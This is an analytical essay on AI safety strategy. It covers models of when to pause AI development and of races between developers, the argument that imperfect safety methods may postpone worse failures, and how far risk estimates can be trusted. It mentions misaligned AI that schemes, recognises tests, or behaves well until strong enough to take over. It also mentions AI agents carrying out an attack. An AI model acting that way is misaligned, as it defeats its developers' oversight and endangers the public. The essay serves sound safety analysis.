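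Gan's scenario runs from an automated coder to a top-expert-dominating AI, two milestones from the AI Futures Project's forecasts. At full speed, the transition takes 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, which here means permanently losing control of AI. Three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months, when the models are most capable and improve fastest.

As before, an extra month of waiting is worthwhile if it removes more hazard than it adds. A 75 percent chance of catastrophe corresponds to a total hazard of about 1.39, because 1 − exp(−1.39) is 0.75. At the usual level of effort, a month of safety research lowers all later hazard by about 8 percent. A month of waiting at the very beginning removes about 0.119 from the total hazard and adds only 0.002, because the first model isn't very dangerous. By month 16, another month would do more harm than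 good, because the model in use is so dangerous and so little of the hazard still lies ahead that the research would prevent less harm than the wait would risk.

Gan's scenario therefore favours an early pause, while Bostrom prefers a late one. They disagree partly because they assume different things about research. In Gan's scenario, safety research lowers later hazard by about 64 percent a year from the start. Bostrom expects slightly faster progress than that, but only in the first months after AGI arrives. When Gan assumes that safety research becomes three times as productive by the end, and that half of the early knowledge stops being useful, the best time to begin a 12-month pause moves from the start to month nine. But the later pause leaves a 27 percent risk of catastrophe, compared with 30 percent for the early one, so the date matters far less than whether there is a pause at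 all.

### Two promises that may conflict

People who want to slow AI down often promise both to limit the danger and to avoid falling far behind a rival. Gan asks whether a regulator can keep both promises. In the scenario, the hazard may never exceed a ceiling of about 0.049 a month for three companies together, and no level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late. The calculation has four steps:

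1. Without any safety knowledge, the state hazard of the final model would be 2.82 a month, enough to make a catastrophe 94 percent likely within a month. That is about 57 times the ceiling.
2. Safety research has to halve this hazard about 5.8 times to bring it down to the ceiling.
3. If all computing power goes to safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work takes at least 17.2 months.
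4. Development may last 30 months, made up of 18 months at full speed and 12 months of delay.

The 17.2 months fit within the 30, but nobody knows how productive safety research is. If it is less than about 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, the work takes more than 30 months, and no plan can keep both promises. The minimum productivity is actually higher than that, because a company that puts all its computing power into safety research has none left to develop its models.

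Gan proposes a plan that would work if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as assumed. The company spends the first year using all its computing power for safety research, then develops its models at the original pace, a year late. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so development takes one eighth of it instead of half, and the rest can go to safety research. At 69 percent productivity, the plan leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent for full-speed development at the assumed productivity. If productivity is between 57 and 69 percent of the assumed level, it is unclear whether any plan would work.

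Customers get nothing for 30 months under this plan. Gan counts this as a loss of 13 percent of the services they would have received over five years, but all of those over two. In the model, computing power keeps growing anyway, but a company with no customers would probably struggle to pay for four times as many chips unless a government or very patient investors funded it. If safety research is as productive as assumed, another version of the plan needs only 7.5 months of pure safety research and reduces five-year services by 4.1 percent, though customers still lose about half of their services in the first two years. It also leaves an 8 percent risk.

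The company also must not use its new computing power to catch up. Bostrom and others worry about an *overhang*, in which hardware keeps improving during a pause and AI then advances explosively when the pause ends. Gan's plan avoids this by keeping development at its original pace. If training more capable models faster is much more dangerous, a company that went back to spending half its computing power on development could lose some of the safety it gained by waiting.

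Waiting also helps less if safety knowledge doesn't carry over to stronger models. If half of that knowledge stops applying as capability rises, Gan's plan needs research to be more productive than the scenario assumes. Spending a year on an imperfect method that fixes the failures of current models may reduce the danger quickly, but a slower, more robust method that still works on much more capable models could be a better use of the time.

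Slowing down can raise the chance of catastrophe if safety research produces nothing. Gan considers a rule that cuts capability research to 7.7 percent of a company's computing power, which delays the final milestone by a year. Without any benefit from safety research, the rule raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because people spend longer with dangerous models.

### Which of Gan's numbers are judgments

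These risks are all estimates rather than measurements. Gan takes five inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project: 18 months at full speed, a 75 percent risk, three leading companies, a year of acceptable delay, and the judgment that government limits on each company's risk would lower the 75 percent to 40. Gan then assumes that a 12-month pause would lower the risk by the same amount and works backwards to estimate how productive safety research must be, even though the 40 percent figure was a guess about the effect of government limits.

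Gan chose other inputs as illustrations, including computing power that doubles every six months, an even split between state and step hazard, and the assumption that half of normal safety learning needs no dedicated computing power. The model also stops counting danger once top-expert-dominating AI arrives, on the assumption that an AI still under control could help align its successors. If that AI remained dangerous, the total risk would be higher.

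Many people would put the full-speed risk below 75 percent. Gan mentions a forecasting group's estimate of 25 percent for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and surveys in which the median AI researcher gave 5 to 10 percent. Lower estimates don't change how productive safety research has to be, because Gan lowers the ceiling in the same proportion. But if the full-speed risk were 25 percent, the plan that leaves 8 percent in the main scenario would leave only about 2 percent. So the argument that safety takes a minimum amount of time is much better supported than any estimate of the remaining risk.

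Even a strict ceiling on monthly hazard can allow a high total risk. If the hazard stayed at Gan's ceiling for all 30 months, the total chance of catastrophe would be 77 percent, slightly higher than at full speed. The plan does much better only because its hazard stays far below the ceiling for most of that time. A limit on the total risk over the whole period would be a clearer promise to the public.

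### How rivals change the decision

A rival makes waiting less attractive even to a developer who cares only about preventing a catastrophe. In the first example, the developer waited 25 months for its own risk to fall from 20 percent to about 5.5 percent. If a rival has a 5 percent chance each month of deploying first, with a system that has a 20 percent risk, the developer should instead deploy after nine months, at a risk of about 13 percent. Waiting longer would make its own system safer, but the added chance of the rival deploying its more dangerous system first would outweigh that benefit.

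Most developers also want to win. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies that compete for a commercial prize and share the risk of catastrophe. When they race, they take 18 months to get from the automated coder to top-expert-dominating AI. A common rule that slowed them all to the pace that is best for them jointly would extend this to 69 months and reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 4 percent.

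The companies in this model would all be better off with the common rule, but each gains by going faster than the others, because it gets a better chance at the prize and bears only part of the extra danger. The 18 months is an input to the model and not a finding, since Gan chose the strength of the competition to make the companies race at the assumed speed. The size of the gap also depends on the risk estimates from the AI Futures Project. But even without exact numbers, it is plausible that one company's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, since its rivals only partly match its slowdown.

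Open publication could remove the incentive to race. If every company published each capability advance immediately, none could get ahead, and in Gan's model they would all slow down to the common pace. But real companies publish late and keep a lot secret, and publishing would also help rivals in other countries.

Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that making the catastrophe worse may not discourage a race. Suppose a company can deploy now, with an 80 percent chance of winning a prize and a 20 percent chance of a catastrophe that destroys everyone. If it waits, its rival will deploy with the same 20 percent risk. Because the catastrophe is equally likely either way, only the prize affects the decision, no matter how terrible the catastrophe would be. Tan calls the conditions in which companies deploy even though they expect to lose more than they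 gain the "suicide region". The region grows as the catastrophe gets worse, because the expected loss exceeds the expected gain under more conditions, but companies still deploy.

This cancellation depends on the risk being the same whoever deploys. If waiting would lower the chance of catastrophe from 20 to 15 percent, for example because the rival would feel less pressure and test its system for longer, the size of the catastrophe matters again. The company should then wait if it considers the catastrophe more than 16 times as bad as winning the prize is good. Most people would probably agree that extinction is at least that bad compared with a commercial victory. Tan's argument is therefore strongest when a company is sure that its rival will deploy soon and be no more careful than itself.

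A 2025 race model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon gives more reason for hope. They found that two players can both stay cautious if each thinks the harm from misaligned AI is larger than the advantage of being first. Tan attributes the different results to timing, since Abraham, Kavner and Moon's players choose whether to start racing, while Tan's are already in a race and expect the other side to speed up. If Tan is right, an agreement to slow down is much easier to reach before the last stage of a race than during it.

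Tan suggests two ways to change the incentives: making developers legally liable for the damage their systems cause, or requiring the winner to share its profits with the others. Nobody could collect damages after extinction, but Tan replies that developers can't know in advance whether a failure would be survivable, so the threat of liability could still make them more careful. Profit-sharing doesn't have this problem, since it reduces what a company gains by deploying first.

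### Pauses and proposals so far

Bostrom thinks a pause by the leading developer is relatively attractive. It needs no new authority to enforce it, and it is unlikely to become permanent because it ends when a competitor catches up. But the developer can wait only as long as its lead lasts, and Bostrom says current leads are a few months.

The companies' pauses are much shorter than the waits in most of these models. OpenAI paused for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic plans to wait just as long before it uses a new model to improve later ones. Stopping all capability research for 14 days at the start of Gan's scenario would lower the risk only from 75 to about 74 percent. Repeated waits would lower it further, but only if researchers used them to make the next model safer.

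These pauses are still evidence against the bleakest reading of Tan's model, which predicts that "warning shots" (disasters too small to destroy everyone) won't slow the race. OpenAI did slow down somewhat after a warning. But a two-week pause gives up little of a lead, and a case where a company had to choose between safety and first place would be a stronger test of Tan's prediction.

Outside the companies, the AI Futures Project has proposed four ways to slow the leading American developers, which Gan describes in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*:

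- a temporary pause on improving the most capable models, with all computing power going to customers
- minimum shares of computing power for customers and for published safety research, for example 70 and 25 percent
- a delay of, for example, nine months before developers can use new models for AI research
- a limit on the risk that each company may create, for example a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per month, with outside assessors judging the risk

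Anthropic's 14-day wait resembles the third proposal but is about a twentieth as long. In Gan's tests, such delays were among the least dependable rules. A delay long enough to use up a year of lead raised the chance of catastrophe by as much as 12 points or lowered it by as much as 36, depending on how safety research works. Such a delay slows development mostly near the end, when each extra month with the existing models is most dangerous. Rules that move computing power into safety research early lowered the risk in every version Gan tried. Requiring a minimum share, for example, lowered it by 15 to 71 points.

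Governments have so far let companies set the speed of development. In September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on speed. Gan expects the accord not to slow the race, because each company still gains as much as before by going faster. The audits could lead companies to put more effort into safety. But in the model, if companies keep racing, even requiring every company to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety lowers the risk only from 75 to about 54 percent.

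A limit on each company's risk would address the danger more directly. OpenAI's proposal that developers show sufficient safeguards before they pass each capability threshold is similar. Developers would have to make a *safety case*, a documented argument that a system is safe enough, and the AI Futures Project guesses that such a regime could lower the risk from 75 to 40 percent. But assessors would have to measure the risk precisely enough to distinguish a 1 percent monthly chance of catastrophe from a 5 percent chance, for systems that have never caused one and can often recognise tests. If they can't, the limit will depend on their judgment, and companies that want to deploy will have a strong incentive to look for lenient assessors.

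## Checking whether the imperfect method makes things worse

In the formula for comparing the two methods, an imperfect method does harm only if it is less reliable than luck, which would be unusual for a safety method. But even a method that prevents failures can do harm by postponing a failure until the damage is much greater, or by changing what people do in the meantime.

### The doomed rock climber

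*AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, 2024) describes a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet above the ground and asks for chalk, which would help her climb higher but would not prevent the fall. If she falls now, she will break a few bones, but a fall from higher up could kill her, so it would be wrong to give her the chalk.

They argue that AI safety measures may work like the chalk. The argument has four premises:

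1. A safety failure is certain to happen. A "failure" here is an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the result to be.
3. We should expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we use the safety measure than if we don't.
4. We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

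It follows that we shouldn't use the safety measure. The second and third premises are about averages, so a few exceptions, such as a powerful AI whose failure does little damage, don't refute the argument. The argument also doesn't apply to most ordinary precautions, such as locking your door, because they don't lead to more powerful threats.

In response to *AI Safety*, a commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that the main safety measure people argue for is a pause in development. A pause isn't like chalk, since it keeps the climber where she is. But Cappelen and his co-authors mention a ban on some AI research as a possible consequence of their argument, so the objection mostly clarifies which measures the argument covers. Training and monitoring are much more like chalk, because they let developers keep building more powerful systems.

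### Fewer failures but more harm

A similar problem can arise even if failure isn't certain. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance of a failure that does 1 unit of harm. An imperfect method cuts the chance to 20 percent, but any failure now comes later and does three times as much harm. (These numbers are illustrations.) The expected harm is:

- Without the method: 0.50 × 1 = 0.5
- With the method: 0.20 × 3 = 0.6

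The method prevents more than half of the failures but still raises the expected harm by a fifth. It makes failure 2.5 times less likely, so it would leave the expected harm unchanged if it made each failure 2.5 times as harmful. If failure is certain with or without the method, as in the first premise, any increase in the harm from failure makes the method worse than doing nothing.

The argument is much weaker if the AI can already do the worst possible damage, because an earlier failure would then do just as much harm. Cappelen and colleagues accept that if there is a maximum level of harm, their argument applies only until AI reaches it. They doubt that there is one, since an AI could do worse than kill everyone. But for someone who mainly wants to avoid extinction or a permanent loss of control, a system that could already cause either is at the maximum. In that case, the method cuts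 expected harm from 0.5 to 0.2. The argument therefore applies mainly to methods that prevent survivable disasters, and hardly at all to a last line of defence against takeover.

The argument also weakens if the imperfect method delays failure long enough for the robust method to arrive. For the imperfect method not to make things worse in the example, the robust method has to arrive in time in just over one sixth of the cases where a failure would otherwise happen. If the robust method needs a breakthrough that takes ten years on average, a delay of about 1.8 years is enough. At the 36-year average implied by Christiano's estimate for ARC, the delay would have to be about 6.6 years. If failure is otherwise certain and the harm triples, the robust method has to arrive in time in two thirds of cases, which requires a delay of 11 years even with the ten-year average.

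| Case | Chance of failure | Harm if it happens | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No method | 50% | 1 | 0.50 |
| Imperfect method, harm triples | 20% | 3 | 0.60 |
| Imperfect method, harm doubles | 20% | 2 | 0.40 |
| Imperfect method, harm already at its maximum | 20% | 1 | 0.20 |
| Harm triples, but the robust method arrives in time in 30% of cases | 14% | 3 | 0.42 |

### Is failure certain?

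Optimists reply that safety could improve faster than the danger grows, so the failure never comes. Cappelen and his co-authors doubt this for three reasons. Every safety measure depends on people and devices that sometimes fail. Safety needs precision, while almost any careless use of great power does damage. And even if safety is usually ahead of danger, a brief lapse is enough to cause a disaster, which will be worse the later it comes.

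These are good reasons to doubt that anyone can make AI perfectly safe forever, but they don't show that failure will come soon. If the risk stays at 0.1 percent a year, a failure is 1 percent likely within ten years, 63 percent likely within 1,000 years, and almost certain eventually. A developer who is choosing a method for this decade could reasonably accept the first premise without letting it affect the choice.

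The published replies to this line of argument mostly concern a companion paper by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, *AI Survival Stories*, which looks a few thousand years ahead. Svarc (2025), in *Defending Alignment*, argues that the companion paper fails to show that extremely powerful AI will come into destructive conflict with people. Countries, for example, have conflicting goals but don't always destroy one another. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne replied that peace between countries depends partly on deterrence, which may not work against an AI far more powerful than people. They added that they were claiming only that alignment's chance of success is lower than optimists think, not proving that it will fail. In one of their examples, the chance that AI destroys humanity is about 6 percent. Someone could accept that figure and still be nearly certain of a failure that kills 10,000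 people, but it suggests that the largest disasters are far from inevitable.

### Limiting the damage

Another response is to reduce the damage a failure would do. In the worked example, cutting the harm from the postponed failure by a sixth would be enough to break even.

Cappelen and his co-authors answer that such measures depend on the same fallible people and devices, and that some damage, such as deaths, can't be undone. The measures may also change when failures happen. Even if the average date stays the same, a wider spread of dates can be worse. Suppose the harm equals the square of the number of years before the failure. A failure after five years does 25 units of harm, but a failure that is equally likely to happen after two or eight years does 34 on average.

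Those who argue that an imperfect method can make things worse concede that some measures both prevent failures and limit them. Chalk only helps a climber get higher, but she can also grab handles fixed to the rock as she falls, so handles may be a good idea. Many AI safety methods seem more like handles than chalk. Restricting what a model can access, for example, blocks some attacks and contains others. The argument is strongest against methods that only make a model behave well until it fails completely.

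### Counting more than the first failure

The most serious weakness in the argument is judging a safety measure by the first failure. Unlike a climb, which ends with a fall, AI development may continue after a failure.

Suppose an AI system gets more powerful each year and has one failure a year for five years, with harms of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. If a safety measure prevents the first four failures, the first failure to occur has a harm of 5 instead of 1, but the total harm falls from 15 to 5. The measure does harm overall only if an early failure would have led people to stop development or make it much safer.

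Cappelen and his co-authors discuss a similar case, in which a terrorist plans to attack a village, then a town, then a city. If only the village can be saved, saving it is obviously right, even though the first successful attack will then be larger. They reply that AI is different, because nobody can be sure that the later disasters will happen anyway. An early AI disaster might lead people to prevent the next one, and averting it could bring the final disaster closer if AI that seems safe attracts more funding.

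Both effects are possible, but the first fits badly with how Cappelen and his co-authors answer another argument. Some people argue that a more severe first failure would teach developers more about preventing the next one. Cappelen and his co-authors respond that people probably can't learn fast enough to keep up with AI. If so, a small early failure is unlikely to teach developers enough either, and would have to help in some other way, most plausibly by persuading governments to stop development.

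### Would an early disaster stop development?

*AI Survival Stories* gives an example of how an imperfect method could make things worse. In 2030, a safety technology stops an AI from destroying a small city. Because no disaster happens, nobody stops AI development, and in 2040 a stronger AI gets past the technology and destroys humanity. If the first AI had destroyed the city, governments might have banned further development in time.

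Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne think an accident is more likely to lead to a ban if it is large, if AI clearly caused it, and if no small change to the system would have prevented it. They point out that the Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships and the Three Mile Island accident held back nuclear construction in the United States, although it injured nobody. But cars kill more than a million people a year, and no country has banned them for it.

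Sterri and Skjelbred (2025), in *Automation and its Discontents*, object that it is probably wrong to make serious accidents much more likely for the sake of a ban that may never come or may not be needed. They also doubt that accidents would lead to a timely ban. Companies could present a small accident as a fault they can fix, and a very large one might come too late. There may be no useful accident at all if a misaligned AI behaves well until it is strong enough to win.

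Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne replied that they don't support causing or allowing accidents. If an accident happens, they want people to be ready to use it to win a ban. They accept that preventing a particular accident may be right, because the accident would do direct harm and might hardly affect the chance of a ban. This position is much more modest than the climber argument, and it gives nobody a reason to withhold a safety method.

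Even without the ethical objection, the evidence that early disasters help is weak. *Will there be warning shots?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that an early disaster would almost certainly come from an AI much weaker than a superintelligence, so the response might not restrict superintelligence at all. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* argues that several warnings have already failed because even experts disagreed about what they meant. The Hugging Face attack in 2026 was much smaller than a destroyed city, but AI agents clearly carried it out, and it led to a two-week pause in some of OpenAI's training rather than a ban. A decision-maker should therefore have strong evidence before counting a prevented disaster as a lost opportunity.

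### False confidence

An imperfect method can also do harm by making people less careful. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a developer will deploy a system only if it believes the risk of catastrophe is below 10 percent. Without a safety method, the developer knows the risk is 20 percent, so it waits for a better method. Waiting carries a 3 percent risk of catastrophe from other causes. An imperfect method then reduces the deployment risk to 15 percent, but the developer believes it is 5 percent and deploys. The total risk has risen from 3 to 15 percent, even though the method made deployment safer. Like the selfish government in Binder's example, this careful developer deploys too early after a real safety improvement, but it does so because it underestimates the risk.

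A safety document can lead people to trust a model too much if its main claim is broader than its evidence. Google DeepMind made a safety case about whether a model could do harm by scheming, which means secretly working against its developers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that the main claim said the model could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned, but the argument covered only harm through scheming, in one kind of use inside the company. Someone who read only that claim could have trusted the model in situations the argument didn't cover. The reviewers recommended narrowing the claim or adding evidence.

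People can also know the risk and get used to it. In 2023 Buck Shlegeris, of Redwood Research, gave a talk on how developers could handle dangerous AI with methods such as using AI models to check other models. He later estimated a 10–20 percent chance of an AI takeover if companies followed such a plan and deployed transformative AI within ten years. He admitted he had lost sight of how terrible that was. He had once thought the danger was much higher, and he spent a lot of time arguing with people who were even more pessimistic, so 10–20 percent had come to feel low. Conversations with two colleagues made him notice the mistake.

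This is one person's experience, but it is telling because he works on these risks full time and had the number available. A possible remedy is to compare a plan with an acceptable level of risk as well as with worse plans. Shlegeris thought people might aim for a total takeover risk of about 1 percent, through better coordination, slower deployment and stronger arguments for safety.

*Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of debates about AI risk, found six speakers who argued that complacency and denial delay safety work, partly because no AI catastrophe has happened yet. This shows that the worry about complacency is common, but not that it is correct. A better safety method would also prevent catastrophes, so it could make people complacent too. People might even trust a supposedly perfect method more than one with known flaws, and check it less.

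False confidence does the most damage when the developer would otherwise have waited. If the developer would have deployed anyway at a 20 percent risk, the method lowers the risk to 15 percent, no matter how wrong the developer's estimate is. Another LessWrong reader remarked that people seem to be rushing ahead even without a promising alignment method. Shlegeris also thought that developers would probably do something even riskier than his plan, so he thought it was worth working to ensure they follow a plan at least as good as his, as well as trying to give them a better one.

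### Competition with the robust method

Work on an imperfect method can take money and people away from the robust one. Imperfect methods often make AI more useful as well as safer, which gives companies a reason to fund them that they don't have for a theory with no product. Sterri and Skjelbred note that training on human feedback has arguably been crucial to the commercial success of AI. That success may also bring forward the date by which the robust method is needed.

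The evidence that imperfect methods displace robust ones is indirect. Google DeepMind's plan focuses on methods that are easy to add to current systems, but that doesn't show that the company would otherwise have funded slow research. If the money for an imperfect method comes from a product budget, the robust method may lose no funding. Researchers are harder to replace than money, since the same few people may be able to do both kinds of work.

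How much displacement matters depends on the baseline. With Fox and Sotala's numbers and a baseline of zero, the imperfect method is better on its own than the robust one, so it is worth having even if it displaces the robust method entirely. With a baseline of 30 percent, the robust method is better on its own, so displacing it can do harm. If work on the imperfect method cut the robust method's chance of being ready in time from 10 percent to less than about 4.5 percent, the two together would do worse than the robust method alone.

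Work on imperfect methods could instead make the robust one more likely to be ready. Sterri and Skjelbred criticise the usual approach, but say that preventing small accidents teaches people how to prevent catastrophic ones. Shlegeris makes a related argument for deliberately producing dangerous behaviour in test models, so that researchers can check whether a technique fixes something close to the real problem. Today they often have to rely on loose analogies. If such lessons raised the robust method's chance of being ready from 10 to 12 percent, the chance of a good outcome with both methods would rise from 41 percent to about 42.

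The lessons may not carry over, however. If a model behaves well until it is powerful enough to take over, researchers would learn little about its real aims before then. Finding out why a method fails is more likely to help than adjusting the method until the failures stop. ARC, for example, needs to understand trained networks and to define the behaviour it wants to rule out, so a careful study of a monitor's mistakes could help it, while a slightly better score on a safety test probably wouldn't.

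### Questions to ask before relying on an imperfect method

1. **Could the AI already do the worst harm you care about?** If so, postponing a failure can't make it worse, and the climber argument doesn't apply.
2. **If not, how much worse would a later failure be?** The method passes this test if it reduces the chance of failure by a larger factor than the harm grows. A fall from 50 to 20 percent can make up for harm that grows up to 2.5 times.
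3. **What will happen in the time gained?** Someone should be working on a method that could be ready before the postponed failure. If nobody is, the delay may only let the AI become more dangerous.
4. **Would people stop development after an early failure?** If they would probably carry on, preventing the failure is worthwhile even if the next one is larger.
5. **Would the developer wait if it didn't have this method?** If it would, an outside reviewer should check the risk estimate before anyone deploys, and should compare it with a limit chosen in advance.
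6. **Who would work on the robust method if this project didn't exist?** If the answer is the same people, the project should have to show what it will teach them. If the answer is nobody, there is little to displace.

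## Judging how far the calculation can be trusted

Several of these questions depend on numbers that nobody has measured. People can still put guesses into the formulas and get totals to the nearest percentage point, but that precision doesn't make the guesses more accurate. The totals are useful only if the same option still comes out ahead when the guesses change by reasonable amounts.

### Changing the inputs

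Suppose a funder is comparing a theoretical project like ARC's with better training and monitoring. With the earlier formula, including the baseline, and the starting values in the table below, the totals are:

- Robust: 0.30 + 0.10 × (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.36
- Imperfect: 0.30 + 0.70 × (0.50 − 0.30) = 0.44

The imperfect method wins by 8 percentage points. To test this result, the funder notes whether each number is a measurement, an expert's estimate or an invention. The funder then changes one number at a time over a plausible range, keeps the others at their starting values, and records where the ranking reverses. (The ranges here are invented too.)

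| Input | Where it comes from | Starting value | Range tried | When the robust method becomes better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust method's readiness | Expert estimate (Christiano's, for ARC) | 10% | 5–20% | Above 23%, outside the range |
| Robust method's reliability | Invented | 90% | 50–100% | Never |
| Imperfect method's readiness | Expert forecasts of the deadline, with an invented speed of research | 70% | 50–95% | Below 30%, outside the range |
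| Imperfect method's reliability | Measured test failures, with an invented chance that a failure is catastrophic | 50% | 20–80% | Below 39% |
| Baseline | Invented | 30% | 10–50% | Above 43% |

Only the last two inputs reverse the ranking within their ranges. The baseline chance that AI goes well by luck does so only because the imperfect method's reliability is held at 50 percent. Someone who thinks that chance is higher will probably also expect more from an imperfect method, so the ranking may not change.

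The remaining input, the imperfect method's reliability, is the only one based on any measurement, but it also depends on a guess about how many serious failures are catastrophic. The earlier figure of 53 percent for Astra's reliability over a billion tasks assumed that one in a million is. If it is one in 100,000, reliability falls to 0.2 percent, and if it is one in ten million, reliability rises to 94 percent. Because changing the guess can move the answer almost anywhere, running more simulated tasks to refine the measured failure rate would barely help.

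Changing one input at a time can also miss combinations that reverse the result. If the robust method's readiness rises to 20 percent, the imperfect method still wins by 44 to 42. If the imperfect method's readiness falls to 50 percent instead, it still wins by 40 to 36. But if both changes happen, the robust method wins by 42 to 40. The funder has to judge whether that combination is plausible. An early deadline would make both methods less likely to be ready, so the reversal would need another cause, such as a breakthrough in theory while work on monitoring runs late.

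The funder can also try every combination of the lowest and highest values in the table, which gives 32 cases. The imperfect method is the better choice in all 16 cases where it is 80 percent reliable. Where it is only 20 percent reliable, the robust method is the better choice in 11 of the 16. With these ranges, the funder would learn more from a better estimate of the imperfect method's reliability than from debating the other four numbers.

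Few people have tested influential AI forecasts this way. RAND's researchers write in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that some well-known models depend on quantities whose estimates differ by orders of magnitude, such as the computing power of the human brain. They want independent teams to rebuild the models, vary the inputs and look for scenarios in which the predictions fail. Gan's risk figures, which start from another group's judgments, need the same testing.

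### Allowing for a flawed argument

A sensitivity test changes the numbers but keeps the formula, and the formula itself could be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is really the risk *if the argument behind it is sound*. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. The full risk is:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

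Suppose a developer calculates that a robust method has a 1 percent chance of failing, but there is a 10 percent chance that the argument behind this figure is unsound, in which case the method is 50 percent likely to fail. The overall risk of failure is then 0.90 × 0.01 + 0.10 × 0.50, or 5.9 percent. The 10 percent is the chance of a flaw in the reasoning about the method, including any reasoning about how likely it is to be perfect, whereas the probability of non-perfection concerns a flaw in the method itself.

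Five of the 5.9 percentage points of risk come from the possible mistake. If more work brought the calculated risk down from 1 percent to one in a million, the full risk would fall only to 5.0 percent. Beyond some point, the developer should stop refining the calculation and start looking for mistakes in it.

The correction is proportionally largest for tiny risks. Ord and his co-authors imagine a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the real risk is just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. A physicist quoted in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, but no single argument is reliable enough to support a number that small.

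For moderate risks, the correction matters much less. With the numbers above, a calculated risk of 50 percent stays at 50, and one of 99.9 percent falls to about 95. The correction should therefore worry someone with a proof of safety, and make someone who has calculated a near-certain catastrophe a little less sure. In the funder's example, lowering the robust method's reliability couldn't reverse the ranking. But a developer who will deploy only if the risk is below a fixed limit, say 2 percent, would go ahead on a calculated risk of 1 percent and should refuse once it is corrected to 5.9 percent.

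### How often arguments are flawed

An argument can fail because of its background theory, its model of the particular case, or its calculations. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, using a theory that was inadequate because he didn't know about radioactive heating. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 understood the physics, but their model left out a reaction that supplied most of the energy, so the bomb released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. As for calculations, a check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found errors in roughly 11 percent of the statistical results, mostly from rounding and copying.

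Suppose an AI safety argument has a 5 percent chance of relying on an inadequate theory, a 4 percent chance of using a wrong model even if the theory is adequate, and a 1 percent chance of containing a calculation error. The chance that all three are sound is 0.95 × 0.96 × 0.99, or about 90 percent. That leaves about a 10 percent chance that the argument is flawed, which is the figure used above, though these three figures are also invented. Ord and his co-authors estimate from retractions that at least one scientific paper in a thousand has a serious flaw. The rate is probably higher for AI safety arguments, since the field is young and nobody has seen the event they are about.

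One analysis of the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York used an argument of about 30 steps to put the chance that it would destroy the Earth below two in a billion per year. If each step had even a one in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the argument would have a 0.3 percent chance of containing at least one, which is more than a million times the calculated risk. After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the safety case had treated the Earth's survival as evidence, although nobody could have observed anything else. They corrected the mistake and got an even lower risk. So a flawed argument means that people had less reason for confidence than they thought, not that the danger is real.

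Extra uncertainty usually raises a very small risk estimate, because almost any alternative to one in a billion is higher. It could just as easily lower a moderate one. Ord and his co-authors argue that a second, independent argument helps a lot, so confidence can be justified even though every argument might be flawed. If two arguments each have a 10 percent chance of being unsound, both are unsound only 1 percent of the time, and the developer's 5.9 percent falls to about 1.5 percent. Physicists did something similar for the Large Hadron Collider. They argued that any black holes it made would evaporate, that those that didn't would probably keep an electric charge that made them easy to rule out, and that any remaining dangerous kind would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

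Two arguments for the safety of an AI system may not be independent. If both rely on tests that the model can recognise as tests, one mistake could invalidate both, and the second argument would add little assurance.

The hardest number to estimate is the risk if the argument is wrong. If that risk is 10 percent instead of 50, the developer's full risk falls from 5.9 percent to 1.9 percent. A reasonable choice is the risk the developer would have estimated without the argument. With a baseline of 30 percent, that would be 70 percent, and the full risk would be 7.9 percent. Nobody should treat any of these results as the true figure, but they all show that the calculated 1 percent is too low.

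### Which way the simplifications push the answer

Some errors in the formula are deliberate simplifications, and it is often possible to say which way they push the answer.

**The formula treats success as all or nothing.** A monitor that misses an attack may still limit the damage, and an unfinished theory may still help people build better monitors. The formula leaves out these benefits, so it underrates both methods. The effect on the ranking is unknown. In the funder's example, the robust method is unfinished in 90 of 100 futures, so partial results could matter a lot. But they would have to raise the chance of a good outcome by about 9 percentage points in each of those futures to close the gap between the methods.

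**The calculation assumes a single decision-maker**, which makes its totals too high. In the model from *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, developers spend less on safety when they are evenly matched and more when one has an overwhelming advantage. A funder may therefore pay for a method that developers use only in part, or not at all. The bias favours methods that make AI slower or more expensive, because a rival gains by skipping them. It probably also favours the robust method, because competition brings the deadline forward, and slow research is then the least likely to finish in time.

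**The calculation assumes two fixed methods.** This makes the best available plan look worse than it is, because people can combine methods, improve them or postpone the deadline. It also somewhat underrates the imperfect method in particular, since engineers can repair it as they use it. But the higher of two uncertain estimates tends to be too high. Suppose two methods are both 40 percent reliable, and each estimate is equally likely to be 10 points too high or too low. If the errors are independent, the higher estimate averages 45 percent. The overestimate grows when there are more methods to choose from.

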